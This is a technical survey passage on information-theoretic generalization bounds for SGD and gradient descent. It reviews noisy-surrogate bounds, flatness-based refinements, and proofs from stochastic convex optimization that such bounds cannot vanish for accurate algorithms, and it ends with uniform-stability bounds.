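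| Noise per step $\sigma$ | Gradient variance | Gradient sensitivity | Loss change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 100 | 20 | 0.08 |
| 0.000085 | 12 | 20 | 6 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 20 | 825 |

No noise level makes this bound useful. The middle term alone stays below 1 only if $\mu\tau<0.25$, and gradient descent would then cover at most 22% of the distance to a minimum, even along the direction with the highest curvature. But the factor $d$ is a worst case. Near a minimum with curvature $h_j$ in direction $j$, $\mu^2d$ becomes $\sum_jh_j^2$ and $\mu d$ becomes $\sum_jh_j$. These sums are much smaller if only a few directions have high curvature.

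The noise level $\sigma^3=R\eta\sqrt{Tv/(nb)}/(\mu dT)$ minimizes the sum of the first and last terms and leaves

$$|\text{gap}|\le3\left(\frac{R^2v\mu d\,\tau^2}{nb}\right)^{1/3}+\sqrt2\,R\mu\tau\sqrt{\frac dn}.$$

For a constant step size, the first term grows like $T^{2/3}$ and the second like $T$. In a single pass $T=n/b$, so the rate in $n$ depends on the step size and the minibatch size:

| Step size $\eta$ | Minibatch size $b$ | Steps $T$ | Rate of the bound |
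|---|---|---|---|
| constant | constant | $\propto n$ | grows like $\sqrt n$ |
| $\propto1/\sqrt n$ | constant | $\propto n$ | constant |
| $\propto1/n$ | constant | $\propto n$ | $n^{-1/3}$ |
| $\propto1/\sqrt n$ | $\propto\sqrt n$ | $\propto\sqrt n$ | $n^{-1/2}$ |

Neu and colleagues give the last three rows. (For the third, they print $\sigma$ of order $n^{-4/3}$, but the rate requires $\sigma^2$ of that order.) In the two cases where the bound vanishes, the training time $\tau$ does not grow with the data. The classic choice is steps of order $1/\sqrt n$ with small minibatches. For convex losses, other methods prove a rate of $1/\sqrt n$ for this choice, so the constant in the second row is a weakness of the bound. A better choice of noise cannot always fix this, because on some convex problems Gaussian perturbation of the final weights fails at every noise level.

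Neu and colleagues did not measure their bound. They call the work a first step, doubt that anyone could prove matching lower bounds, and expect it to be extremely hard to test empirically whether the bound uses the right quantities. They also point out that the bound does not reflect any benefit from averaging the weights over a run, although averaging is known to make training more stable. They attribute this to the step in the proof that moves from the final weights to the whole path, and see no simple fix.

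### Removing the gradient sensitivity

The gradient sensitivity is present because the prediction uses the population gradient at the noisy weights. Wang and Mao (2021), in *On the Generalization of Models Trained with SGD*, predict each gradient with its average over all training samples instead. This average is a fixed vector, so noise cannot change it. The unpredictable part is then the gradient dispersion,

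$$\bar V_t=\mathbb E\|g_t-\mathbb E\,g_t\|^2,$$

and the maximum-entropy argument used for SGLD gives

$$|\text{gap}|\le\sqrt{\frac{R^2d}{n}\sum_{t=1}^T\log\left(1+\frac{\eta_t^2\bar V_t}{d\sigma_t^2}\right)}+|D_\mu-D_S|.$$

The dispersion is generally larger than $V_t$, because it includes differences between runs that have reached different weights. But it shrinks when the gradients become small at the end of training, while the sensitivity grows as the noise accumulates. Wang and Mao compared the first terms of the two bounds for a fully connected network on MNIST and a convolutional one on CIFAR10, and found that the first term of their bound was much smaller.

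With constant noise, they could also optimize $\sigma$ and obtain a formula without it. This takes two further steps. They assume that noise does not lower the population loss, which lets them drop $D_\mu$, and they approximate $D_S$ by half the noise variance times the total curvature $H$, the sum of the second derivatives of the training loss at the final weights. Up to higher-order terms,

$$\text{gap}\le\frac32\left(\frac{R^2T}{n}\,H\sum_{t=1}^T\eta_t^2\bar V_t\right)^{1/3}.$$

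Dropping $D_\mu$ removes the cancellation that made the bound exact for the sample mean, so the bound now depends on all the curvature and not just on the difference between training and new data. With 10,000 steps of size 0.01 on 50,000 examples, $R=1/2$ and a dispersion of 1, the bound is below 1 only if the total curvature is below 6. The rate for a single pass has not improved either, because steps of order $1/\sqrt n$ with small minibatches still give a bound that is constant in $n$.

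For linear regression with inputs of length 1, the total curvature is 1 and the squared gradient is twice the loss, so the number of weights drops out. The bound is then

$$3\left(\frac{R^2T}{4n}\sum_{t=1}^T\eta_t^2\,\mathbb E\,\ell(W_{t-1},Z)\right)^{1/3}.$$

In a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, only the active units add to the bound. Wang and Mao take this as a theoretical reason why networks with few active units might generalize better.

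Wang and Mao estimated the bound for a one-hidden-layer network on MNIST and for AlexNet on CIFAR10. As they varied the width and the share of random labels, the estimate followed the trend of the true generalization gap. It fell as the networks became wider, even though wider networks have more parameters. These results are evidence only about the trend. Wang and Mao plot both curves on a logarithmic scale and do not claim that the bound is below 1. They also estimated the dispersion from single batches with fixed initial weights, which presumably leaves out some of the variation between training samples that the theorem includes.

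With noisy labels, the dispersion first fell while training and test accuracy rose together, then climbed to a peak as the network began to memorize the wrong labels, and fell again once the network had fitted them. Wang and Mao used this pattern to limit memorization. Whenever the gradient was longer than it had been a set number of steps earlier, they cut it to a fraction of that earlier length. On MNIST with 20% of the labels random in both the training and test sets, test accuracy stayed at about 80%, close to the best possible.

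### From the proof to a training method

The loss-change part of the bound is small if the final weights lie in a flat region, where small perturbations hardly change the loss. Wang and Mao turned this into a training method, Gaussian model perturbation, which minimizes

$$(1-\rho)\,L_S(w)+\rho\cdot\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^kL_S(w+\delta_i),\qquad\delta_i\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I_d).$$

Each update evaluates the loss at the current weights and at $k$ randomly perturbed copies. The experiments train VGG16, a convolutional network, with $\rho=0.5$ and $\sigma=0.03$, and compare the results with published figures for other methods. MixUp trains on blends of two images, and adversarial model perturbation (AMP) perturbs the weights in a direction that increases the loss instead of a random one. The table gives test accuracy in percent. The third data set, CIFAR-100, has 100 classes.

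| Method | SVHN | CIFAR10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 96.86 | 93.68 | 72.16 |
| MixUp | 96.91 | 94.52 | 73.19 |
| AMP | 97.27 | 94.35 | 74.40 |
| Gaussian perturbation, $k=3$ | 97.18 | 94.33 | 74.45 |
| Gaussian perturbation, $k=10$ | 97.09 | 94.45 | 75.09 |

The gain over plain training is largest on CIFAR-100, at almost 3 points, and is below 1 point on the other two datasets. The results support the idea that flat regions are worth seeking, but they are little evidence of how tight the bound is, because a loose bound can also lead to a good method.

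### Noise that depends on the past

These bounds depend on how the network is parameterized, because the noise is equal in every direction. If a network multiplies its input by $w_1w_2$, doubling $w_1$ and halving $w_2$ leaves every prediction the same but changes how much a given amount of noise affects the loss. Neu and colleagues extend their theorem to noise with any covariance matrix $\Sigma_t$, so that the noise can be strong in flat directions and weak in steep ones. But the matrices must be fixed before training, when nobody knows which directions will be flat.

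Partohaghighi lets $\Sigma_t$ depend on the weights, minibatches and gradients of earlier steps, though not on the current minibatch or anything later. The noise could then follow, for example, a moving average of squared gradients like the one in Adam. The difficulty is that earlier gradients depend on the training sample, so the shape of the noise can itself reveal something about the sample. The proof must predict this shape with a reference covariance $\Sigma_t^{\text{ref}}$ that does not use the sample, and each step adds

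$$\frac12\,\mathbb E\left[\operatorname{tr}\big((\Sigma_t^{\text{ref}})^{-1}\Sigma_t\big)-d+\log\frac{\det\Sigma_t^{\text{ref}}}{\det\Sigma_t}\right]$$

nats to the limit on the information. This is the KL divergence between two Gaussian distributions that differ only in covariance. It also replaces $\Sigma_t$ with $\Sigma_t^{\text{ref}}$ as the yardstick for the gradient variance and sensitivity.

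In a large network, this penalty can make the bound vacuous. A variance 10% larger than predicted in every direction adds only 0.0023 nats per weight, but with 1.65 million weights that is 3,900 nats per step. For a loss between 0 and 1 and 50,000 examples, the penalty from 26 such steps alone would push the bound to 1.

The penalty is zero if the reference can match the noise exactly. This is possible if the noise schedule is fixed in advance, depends only on randomness independent of the data, or can be computed from the noisy path. Otherwise, one can run SGD on an independent sample and use the covariance from that run as the reference. The penalty is then small only if the rule gives similar noise for both samples.

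Partohaghighi's contribution is theoretical. The paper describes how to estimate the bound's terms during a training run, but the estimates are a diagnostic, not a certified bound. There is no evidence yet that history-dependent noise brings the bound below 1 or makes it follow the true gap.

### A shift that depends on the whole run

Neu and colleagues noticed that their bound improves with larger minibatches, although in practice these often lead to worse generalization. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD*, confirmed the problem for Wang and Mao's bound by training ResNet-18, a deep convolutional network, on CIFAR10 with different minibatch sizes. As the minibatches became smaller, the true generalization gap fell but the bound rose. The loss-change term moved roughly in the same direction as the gap,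 while the term for the information along the path moved in the opposite direction.

Their remedy adds a second imaginary path between the real one and the noisy one. They call it omniscient because it may depend on everything in the run: the training data, the order of the minibatches, and even later steps. It ends at $W_T+G$, where $G$ is a shift chosen separately for each run, and the Gaussian noise comes on top. For a given $G$, the best way to spread the shift over the steps leaves the same unpredictable remainder in each of them. The sum over steps then collapses to a single distance. With $\Delta W=W_T-W_0$ and total noise variance $s^2$,

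$$\text{gap}\le\sqrt{\frac{R^2}{ns^2}\,\mathbb E\big\|\Delta W-\mathbb E[\Delta W]+G\big\|^2}+P_G+P_N.$$

$P_G$ is how much the shift raises the training loss on average, minus how much it raises the population loss, and $P_N$ is the same difference for the noise. A shift that depends on the training data can reduce the information by pulling each run back towards the average run, because if all runs ended at the same point, their final weights would reveal nothing about the training data.

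To choose $G$, Peng and colleagues approximate the losses to second order and balance the distance against $P_G$. Ignoring a correction for the slope of the loss, the shift removes the fraction

$$\frac{2\lambda C}{2\lambda C+h}$$

of a run's deviation from the average along a direction with curvature $h$. The number $C$ depends on the sample size and the total curvature, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the distance gets. For moderate $\lambda$, the shift removes almost all the deviation in flat directions and leaves most of it in steep ones. Runs on different samples can therefore differ widely in flat directions at little cost to the bound. Peng and colleagues conclude that SGD generalizes better if the directions in which its final weights vary most are also the flattest.

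For each setting, they trained six ResNet-18 models on different splits of the CIFAR10 training set and measured the generalization gap in capped cross-entropy. The bound rose and fell with the true gap as they varied the minibatch size and the learning rate. With a large $\lambda$, it also tracked the gap as they varied the amount of data, label noise, width, depth and weight decay. They report that the bound was only a few percent above the true gap and much tighter than earlier bounds. With capped cross-entropy, a bound is vacuous when it reaches the cap rather than 1, and a bound this close to the true gap is well below the cap.

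But the closeness comes from using $\lambda=10^9$ in the results for learning rate and minibatch size. At this value, the fraction is practically 1 in every direction, so the shift moves each run to its starting point plus the average movement of all runs, a point that does not depend on the run's own training data. Weights independent of the data have no generalization gap, so in this limit $P_G$, the change in the gap caused by the shift, is the entire gap, and the inequality reduces to the trivial statement that the gap is at most itself.

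Peng and colleagues' measurements agree with this. The information terms almost vanished, and nearly all of the bound came from $P_G$. They name the bound's reliance on population gradients as its main limitation. They estimated those gradients on held-out images, which they could have used to measure the gap directly, and they used a second-order approximation of the loss without bounding its error. The close match between the bound and the gap therefore shows mainly that this approximation follows the gap well, and is weak evidence that the information in SGD's weights explains the gap.

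## Proofs that no noise level gives a vanishing bound

In one dimension, adding noise to the sample mean brings the Xu–Raginsky bound down to the true generalization gap. But a model with a million weights needs noise in a million coordinates, and the resulting increases in loss add up.

Take Gaussian examples in $d$ dimensions with total variance 1, or $1/d$ per coordinate, and the loss $\|w-z\|^2$. The sample mean has a population loss of $1+1/n$ and a gap of $2/n$. Gaussian noise with total variance $s$ raises the expected loss by $s$ and leaves the gap unchanged. In each coordinate, the mean has variance $1/(nd)$ across samples and the noise has variance $s/d$, so

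$$I(W;S)=\frac d2\log\left(1+\frac1{ns}\right).$$

The table uses $n=1{,}000$, $d=10^6$ and $R=1$, a constant suited to a loss of order 1. The true gap is 0.002 in every row.

| Loss added by the noise, $s$ | $I(W;S)$ in nats | $\sqrt{2I(W;S)/n}$ | Population loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 47,700 | 9.8 | 1.01 |
| 0.1 | 4,980 | 3.2 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 500 | 1.0 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.1 | 101 |

At $s=1$, the noisy mean of a thousand examples is no better than a single example, whose expected loss is also 2. When $ns$ is large, the bound is about $\sqrt{d/s}/n$. The bound therefore vanishes as $n$ grows if $d$ stays fixed, but in a million dimensions, reducing both the bound and the added loss to 0.1 takes about 32,000 examples. Without noise, the mean's generalization gap is 0.1 after 20 examples.

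Much of the excess comes from setting $R=1$, so this trade-off does not prove that mutual information must fail here. In a million dimensions, the squared distance between the weights and a fresh example has a standard deviation of only about 0.0014. The relaxed condition of Bu and colleagues allows $R$ to be about that size, which makes their individual-sample bound 0.014 at $s=0.01$.

*Fast Rate Generalization Error Bounds* (2022) instead fits the constant to the excess loss, which is the loss of the returned weights minus that of the best weights. Even without noise, the excess loss has a standard deviation of only about $2/\sqrt{nd}$. The weights contain about $d/(2n)$ nats of information about each example, so the bound is about $2/n$, which matches the true gap. For the same problem, *Fast Rate Information-theoretic Bounds on Generalization Errors* (2023) also uses mutual information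 to prove a lower bound on the gap that shrinks at the same rate as the upper bound. An impossibility proof therefore needs a more carefully chosen setting.

### Stochastic convex optimization

Stochastic convex optimization means using random examples to minimize an expected loss $\mathbb E[\ell(w,Z)]$, where the loss is convex in $w$ and the weights must stay in a convex domain. A loss is convex if its value midway between two points is never above the average of its values at those points. Usually the domain also has a finite diameter $D$ and the loss is $L$-Lipschitz.

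The minimax rate, the best error that any algorithm can guarantee on the hardest problem of this kind, is then of order $LD/\sqrt n$, whatever the number of weights $d$. However, some methods that exactly minimize the training loss overfit unless the sample size grows with $d$. As with neural networks, the choice of algorithm matters, and the number of parameters does not explain why learning succeeds. But here the optimal rate is known, which it is not for neural networks, so one can check whether a bound reproduces it.

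The Xu–Raginsky theorem needs a small change here, because a Lipschitz loss can still vary without limit from one example to another. Suppose that the domain is a ball, and subtract from each loss the loss at the ball's center. This doesn't affect the gap, since fixed weights have none. What remains lies between $-LD/2$ and $LD/2$, which gives

$$|\text{gap}|\le LD\sqrt{\frac{I(W;S)}{2n}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad|\text{gap}|\le LD\sqrt{\frac{2\,\text{CMI}}{n}}.$$

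*Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods* (Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, 2022) proves both inequalities and shows that their rate cannot be improved in general. In its example, each data point is one of two opposite vectors with equal probability. The algorithm returns one of two opposite weight vectors, depending on which data vector is more common, so the weights contain one bit of information about the data. The generalization gap is about $0.40\,LD/\sqrt n$, and the first bound is $0.59\,LD/\sqrt n$.

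The proofs concern gradient descent (GD), which computes each gradient on the whole sample, projects the weights back onto the domain after every step and returns the final weights. With $L=1$, a ball of radius 1, $n^2$ steps and a step size of $n^{-3/2}$, uniform stability bounds the generalization gap by $8/\sqrt n$. The final training loss is also within about $1/(2\sqrt n)$ of its minimum. GD therefore attains the minimax rate, and the question is whether an information-theoretic bound can prove this.

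### How gradient descent marks its training set

Haghifam and colleagues answer with a problem in which an example $z$ is a list of $d$ independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1. The weights lie in a ball of radius 1, and with $w(j)$ for coordinate $j$ the loss is

$$\ell(w,z)=\sum_{j=1}^d z(j)\,w(j)^2+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^d z(j)\,w(j)+\max\Big\{\max_j w(j),\,0\Big\},$$

where $\lambda$ is tiny. The dimension is enormous, $d=1.5\,n^2\,2^n$. A given coordinate is zero in all $n$ training examples with probability $2^{-n}$, so about $1.5\,n^2$ coordinates are zero throughout the training set. The paper calls them bad coordinates.

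GD starts at zero, takes $T=2n^2$ steps of size $\eta=1/(n\sqrt{5n})$ and ends up marking exactly the bad coordinates:

1. At the first step only the $\lambda$ term has a gradient. It moves every good coordinate slightly below zero. The bad coordinates stay at exactly zero, because no training example has a 1 there.
2. The largest coordinate is now zero, and only bad coordinates attain it. The gradient of the last term points along one of them, so the next step moves that coordinate to $-\eta$.
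3. Each further step does the same to another bad coordinate, until all of them are at $-\eta$ and the last term no longer has a gradient.

When several coordinates tie for the maximum, the last term has more than one subgradient. The proof uses the one that moves one coordinate at a time.

For $n=20$, the model has 629 million weights and about 600 bad coordinates. After 800 steps, the bad coordinates are at $-0.005$ and all others are within 0.00001 of zero. The bad coordinates add nothing to the training loss because the training examples are zero there. A fresh example has a 1 at about half of them, which adds $\frac12\cdot600\cdot0.005^2=0.0075$ to the population loss. This is essentially the entire gap, and in general it is about $0.15/n$. The theorem states only the general guarantee of order $1/\sqrt n$.

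Someone who sees the marks can identify the training examples. In each CMI pair, the training example is zero at all 600 marks, whereas the other example is zero at all of them with probability $2^{-600}$. The proof shows that CMI is at least $n-1.1$ of a possible $n$ bits for $n\ge16$. For $n=20$ that is 13 nats, and because the loss lies between about 0 and 2, the CMI bound is 2.3. Each mark reveals $n$ zeros in the training set, so $I(W;S)$ is at least $1.2n^3-1$ bits. The Xu–Raginsky bound is therefore about 26 for $n=20$, and it grows with $n$.

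### Noise on the last weights

Can Gaussian noise hide the marks? Suppose that we add independent noise to every coordinate of the last weights and project the result back onto the ball. For $n=20$, the noise has these effects:

| Total length of the noise | Standard deviation per coordinate | Size of a mark relative to the noise | Increase in population loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0000004 | 12,500 | 0.00005 |
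| 0.1 | 0.000004 | 1,250 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.00004 | 125 | 0.49 |

The marks are clearly visible in every row, so the CMI bound stays at 2.3. Noise as large as a mark in each coordinate would have a total length of 125, so projecting onto a ball of radius 1 would leave little except a random direction.

The proof considers two cases, depending on whether the total length of the noise is below or above 0.1. Below 0.1, a simple threshold on each coordinate recovers all the marks with high probability, and CMI is of order $n$. Above 0.1, the noise changes the population loss by at least a positive constant independent of $n$. So at every noise level, the sum of the information term and the changes in training and population loss stays above a positive constant, even though the true gap tends to zero. Choosing the noise level with knowledge of the data distribution would not help. The result also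 holds for longer training with correspondingly smaller steps, as long as the number of GD steps is at least of order $n^2$.

The noisy last weights are the same kind of surrogate that Neu and colleagues use for SGD, but the theorem adds the absolute values of the changes in training loss and population loss. Neu and colleagues' bound contains only the difference between the two changes, and the theorem does not apply to bounds of that kind.

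Haghifam and colleagues argue that this workaround can be uninformative. As the noise grows without limit, the weights become independent of the data, and the inequality reduces to the same trivial statement as Peng and colleagues' bound, that the gap is at most itself.

### PAC-Bayesian and evaluated bounds

The same construction defeats PAC-Bayesian bounds. Such a bound compares two distributions over weights: $P$, which one fixes before seeing the data, and $Q$, the distribution of the noisy weights after training on the actual sample. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the sample, the average gap under $Q$ is at most of order

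$$LD\sqrt{\frac{D(Q\,\|\,P)+\log(n/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Haghifam and colleagues take $P$ to be the average of $Q$ over all samples, the choice that minimizes the expected divergence. With noise below the threshold, the divergence is of order $n^3$ with probability above 0.1 once $n\ge16$. A conditional version, which compares $Q$ with the result of training on other selections from the same pairs, gives a divergence above $0.1n$ with probability at least 1/9. The bounds therefore fail on a constant fraction of samples, but not necessarily on all. It is an open question whether another choice of $P$ would do better with high probability.

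Their other construction concerns tighter measures of information. Individual-sample CMI measures how much the weights reveal about one coin to someone who sees only that coin's pair of examples. Evaluated CMI replaces the weights with the losses they produce on all $2n$ examples, so an algorithm can't inflate the measure by storing a copy of its data in digits of the weights that never affect a prediction.

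Here each example is a vector with a single 1 at one of $2n^2$ positions, and the loss is $-\langle w,z\rangle$ on the unit ball. GD returns a multiple of the sample mean. If the training examples all differ, the weight is $1/\sqrt n$ at each position where a training example has its 1 and zero elsewhere.

Checking which of the two positions has a nonzero weight identifies the training example in a pair. This fails only if the other example shares its position with some training example, which has probability at most $1/(2n)$. The losses identify the training example equally well, because they are $-1/\sqrt n$ for training examples and usually zero for the others. The individual-sample CMI bound therefore stays near $2\sqrt{2\log2}\approx2.35$, while the true gap is about $1/\sqrt n$. The leave-one-out information behind Negrea and colleagues' incoherence bound is even larger, so that bound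 does not vanish either.

This theorem covers GD without noise, and noise could repair the bound in this example. For this distribution, all weights in the ball have population loss within $1/\sqrt d$ of zero. Replacing the weights with pure noise would erase their information about the training data and change the training and population losses by at most about $1/\sqrt n$ each.

### Every accurate algorithm

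A different algorithm might avoid leaving marks. Livni (2024), in *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds*, proves a limit that applies to all of them. Suppose that with $n$ examples an algorithm comes within $\varepsilon<1/54$ of the best population loss on average, for every data distribution. Then for some distribution, up to logarithmic factors,

$$I(W;S)\ \ge\ \sum_{i=1}^n I(W;Z_i)\ \ge\ c\,\frac{d}{\varepsilon^5n^6}.$$

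The algorithm may use any kind of noise, at any point in training. At the minimax rate, $\varepsilon\approx1/\sqrt n$, the information is at least of order $d/n^{7/2}$ and the Xu–Raginsky bound is at least of order $\sqrt d/n^{9/4}$. For any given $n$, the bound is therefore vacuous once $d$ is large enough. The middle expression also rules out a dimension-free upper bound on the information about single examples.

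The hard problem is again to estimate a mean with the loss $\|w-z\|^2$. Each coordinate of an example is $\pm1/\sqrt d$, with its own unknown bias. The proof uses a fingerprinting lemma, a tool that privacy researchers developed to show that accurate statistics leak data. For one coordinate, rescaled to $\pm1$, draw the bias $p$ uniformly between $-1/3$ and $1/3$, and let $\hat p$ be any estimate of it from $n$ tosses $Z_1,\dots,Z_n$ that also lies in this range. Then

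$$\mathbb E\left[\frac{1-9p^2}{9-9p^2}\,(\hat p-p)\sum_{i=1}^n(Z_i-p)+(\hat p-p)^2\right]\ge\frac1{27}.$$

The number 1/27 is the variance of $p$, so an estimate that ignores the tosses and always returns zero has exactly this squared error. If an estimate is more accurate, the first term must make up the difference, so the estimate's error must correlate with the chance deviations of the sample. Only the tosses carry information about $p$, and any estimator that uses them also picks up some of their randomness.

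Livni then proves that correlated variables must share information. If $X$ lies between $-1$ and 1 with mean zero, $Y$ has a mean square of at most 1, and $\mathbb E[XY]=c$, then $I(X;Y)\ge c^4/8$. Summing this information over the coordinates gives a total proportional to $d$.

The theorem describes how the information scales, but its numerical constant is tiny, about $3\times10^{-29}$ in the proof. With that constant, the theorem guarantees one nat per example at $n=10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$ only in more than $10^{46}$ dimensions. The noisy mean with $s=0.01$ reveals that much in two million dimensions. The proof does not establish how much less information a better algorithm could reveal when the dimension is between these two figures.

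The generalization gap in this problem is also easy to bound directly. For this loss, the difference between population and training loss at any weights $w$ is $2\langle w,\bar Z-\mathbb E Z\rangle$, where $\bar Z$ is the sample mean. In the unit ball, this difference is at most twice the error of the sample mean, which averages at most $1/\sqrt n$. The expected gap of every algorithm is therefore at most $2/\sqrt n$ in any dimension.

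Mutual information can still give a bound that depends on the number of weights, $d$. Suppose the algorithm covers the ball with a finite grid and returns the grid point with the lowest training loss. Specifying a grid point takes at most order $d\log n$ nats, so the resulting bound is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, up to logarithmic factors. Older theory gives the same rate without using mutual information.

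### How many examples an accurate algorithm memorizes

A large $I(W;S)$ does not necessarily mean that the weights store many examples. A single example with $d$ binary coordinates can hold $d$ bits, so an algorithm could satisfy Livni's lower bound by memorizing one example in full. CMI is at most one bit per example, and Livni left open whether CMI could reproduce the minimax rate.

An algorithm can lower its CMI by using less data. Suppose it picks 100 of 10,000 examples at random and trains only on those. Its CMI is then at most $100\log2\approx69$ nats, which gives a generalization bound of 0.12 for a loss between 0 and 1. But its excess error is also that of training on 100 examples, about 0.1 instead of 0.01.

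Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization*, prove that no algorithm can do fundamentally better. Any algorithm that reaches accuracy $\varepsilon$ on every distribution with high probability has a CMI of at least order $1/\varepsilon^2$ on some distribution, provided that $d$ is at least of order $n^2\log n$. Random subsampling attains this limit up to logarithmic factors. With $L$ and $D$ fixed, the consequences for the CMI bound are as follows:

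| Accuracy $\varepsilon$ | Smallest possible CMI | CMI bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| $n^{-1/2}$ (minimax rate) | $n$ | constant |
| $n^{-1/3}$ | $n^{2/3}$ | $n^{-1/6}$ |
| $n^{-1/4}$ | $n^{1/2}$ | $n^{-1/4}$ |

The bound does not vanish for algorithms that learn at the best possible rate, though it can for algorithms that waste most of their data. The best guarantee it can then give is of order $n^{-1/4}$. Ignoring constants, guaranteeing an error of 0.01 at that rate takes 100 million examples, compared with 10,000 at the best possible rate.

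A similar result holds for strongly convex losses, which curve upwards at least as fast as a fixed parabola. Algorithms can learn these at rate $1/n$, but reaching an accuracy of $\varepsilon$ requires a CMI of at least order $1/\varepsilon$, so at the best rate CMI is again proportional to $n$. The same lower bounds hold for individual-sample CMI.

The hard problem for general convex losses uses the loss $-\langle w,z\rangle$ on the unit ball and examples with coordinates $\pm1/\sqrt d$. A natural algorithm returns the direction of the sample mean. When the true mean is zero, the inner product of these weights with a training example is about $1/\sqrt n$, while the inner product with a fresh example has mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt d$. For $n=1{,}000$ and $d=10$ million, these values are 0.032 and 0.0003, so the inner product with a training example is about 100 standard deviations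 above the mean for a fresh one.

A fingerprinting argument extends this to any accurate algorithm. The algorithm's weights must correlate with the unknown mean, so for some distribution they also correlate with the training examples. That correlation could be spread so thinly across the examples that none of them can be identified. Attias and colleagues rule this out with a game in which an adversary sees the weights, the data distribution and one example, and decides whether the example was in the training set.

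The adversary must have at most a small, preset chance of ever wrongly identifying a fresh example as a training example over all $n$ rounds. Even so, when an algorithm uses no more data than necessary, the adversary correctly identifies on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ training examples with constant probability. Such algorithms use about $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples, up to logarithmic factors, so the adversary identifies a constant fraction of the sample. For the same reason, no algorithm that attains the best rate on this problem can build its output from a small, fixed number of selected examples.

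### What the theorems cover

The results differ in which algorithms they cover and in how large the model has to be:

| Result | Algorithms | Measures of information | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haghifam and colleagues, marked coordinates | GD, with or without Gaussian noise on the last weights | $I(W;S)$, CMI, PAC-Bayesian divergence | order $n^2\,2^n$ |
| Haghifam and colleagues, single-position examples | GD without noise | individual-sample and evaluated CMI | $2n^2$ |
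| Livni | every accurate algorithm | $I(W;S)$ and the sum of $I(W;Z_i)$ | information grows in proportion to $d$ |
| Attias and colleagues | every accurate algorithm | CMI and individual-sample CMI | order $n^2\log n$ |

Each proof uses a different problem for each sample size, and the number of weights grows with the sample size. None of them shows that a bound must stay constant when the number of weights is fixed and only the data grow. Sefidgaran and colleagues avoid the failure in their bound by compressing the weights first. They also note that Attias and colleagues did not test evaluated CMI.

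"Every accurate algorithm" includes SGLD, the Gibbs algorithm and SGD with noise of any shape, if they are accurate on all distributions. It also includes many surrogates that exist only in a proof, because a surrogate whose population loss stays close to that of an accurate algorithm is accurate too, so its CMI must be large. The result doesn't cover surrogates designed with knowledge of the data distribution, which could simply return the best weights. But for GD with Gaussian noise, the bound doesn't vanish even when the noise level may depend on the distribution.

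The theorems show that the information is unavoidable, but whether a bound fails because of it also depends on the sub-Gaussian constant $R$ that multiplies the information term. In Livni's problem the coordinates of an example are independent, so for any weights in the unit ball the loss is sub-Gaussian with $R=2/\sqrt d$. Inserting this into the Xu–Raginsky bound cancels the factor $d$ in the information. For the noisy mean with 47,700 nats in a million dimensions, the bound would be 0.02 instead of 9.8. But this value of $R$ isn't safe to use when the distribution is unknown. A guarantee for every distribution has to allow for examples that all lie along a single line, in which case the loss can vary by order 1.

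### Why dimension-free formulas for SGLD are no contradiction

The summed bound for SGLD depends on $\beta$, $L$, the training time $\tau$ and the sample size, but not on the number of weights $d$. This seems to conflict with a theorem that the information of every accurate algorithm grows with $d$. Livni resolves the conflict by noting that the theorem covers only accurate algorithms. The SGLD bound holds at any noise level, but too much noise ruins the training loss, and the theorem then no longer applies.

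This is easy to calculate for the loss $\|w-z\|^2$. Suppose $R=1$, gradients have length 2 and the training time is 1. The summed bound is then $\sqrt{2\beta/n}$ in any dimension, or 0.045 for $\beta=1{,}000$ and a million examples. Once the noise has settled, it adds $d/(2\beta)$ to the loss. With ten weights that is 0.005, so SGLD is accurate and has a provably small generalization gap. With a million weights it is 500, so the weights are useless, and the small bound guarantees only that their expected loss is about as high on new data as on the training data.

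To keep the added loss at 0.1 with a million weights, $\beta$ must be 5 million. The bound therefore depends on $d$ through $\beta$, and bringing it down to 0.1 takes a billion examples. The same trade-off applies to Harel and colleagues' upper bound.

The penalty $d/(2\beta)$ arises because this loss is equally steep in all $d$ directions, so noise in any of them raises it. Trained networks, such as those of Negrea and colleagues, tolerate far more noise because most directions hardly affect their predictions. Haghifam and colleagues write that their results cast doubt on using equal noise in every direction to study deep learning. That doubt is reasonable if the method is supposed to work on every convex problem, but the proofs do not show that it must fail for a network with many flat directions.

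## Bounds that survive the counterexamples

In the convex counterexamples, gradient descent marks its training set and still has a small generalization gap. The proof that the gap is small uses no information theory. It relies on uniform stability, a limit on how much the loss can change when one training example changes. Write $W(S)$ for the weights that an algorithm returns on the sample $S$. The algorithm is $\gamma$-uniformly stable if

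$$\mathbb E\,\big|\ell(W(S),z)-\ell(W(S'),z)\big|\le\gamma$$

for every example $z$ and every two samples $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one example. The expectation is over the algorithm's own randomness.

The gap of such an algorithm is at most $\gamma$. To see this, replace the training example $Z_i$ with a fresh one and call the retrained weights $W^i$. Since $Z_i$ had no influence on $W^i$, the expected value of $\ell(W^i,Z_i)$ is the expected population loss. Hence

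$$\text{gap}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb E\big[\ell(W^i,Z_i)-\ell(W,Z_i)\big],$$

and stability limits every term.

### How far one example moves gradient descent

Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, follow two GD runs that start at the same point and use samples differing in one example. Let $\delta_t$ be the distance between the runs after $t$ steps. At any given weights, their gradients differ by at most $2L/n$, because only one of the $n$ examples is different. Convexity takes care of the rest of the gradient: to first order, steps on the same convex loss never drive two points apart. They can overshoot, but this adds at most $4L^2\eta^2$ to the squared distance. Projecting both runs back onto the domain never increases their distance, so

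$$\delta_{t+1}^2\le\delta_t^2+4L^2\eta^2+\frac{4L\eta}{n}\,\delta_t.$$

Solving this recurrence and multiplying the distance by $L$ gives, with slightly rounded constants,

$$|\text{gap}|\le4L^2\left(\eta\sqrt T+\frac{\eta T}{n}\right).$$

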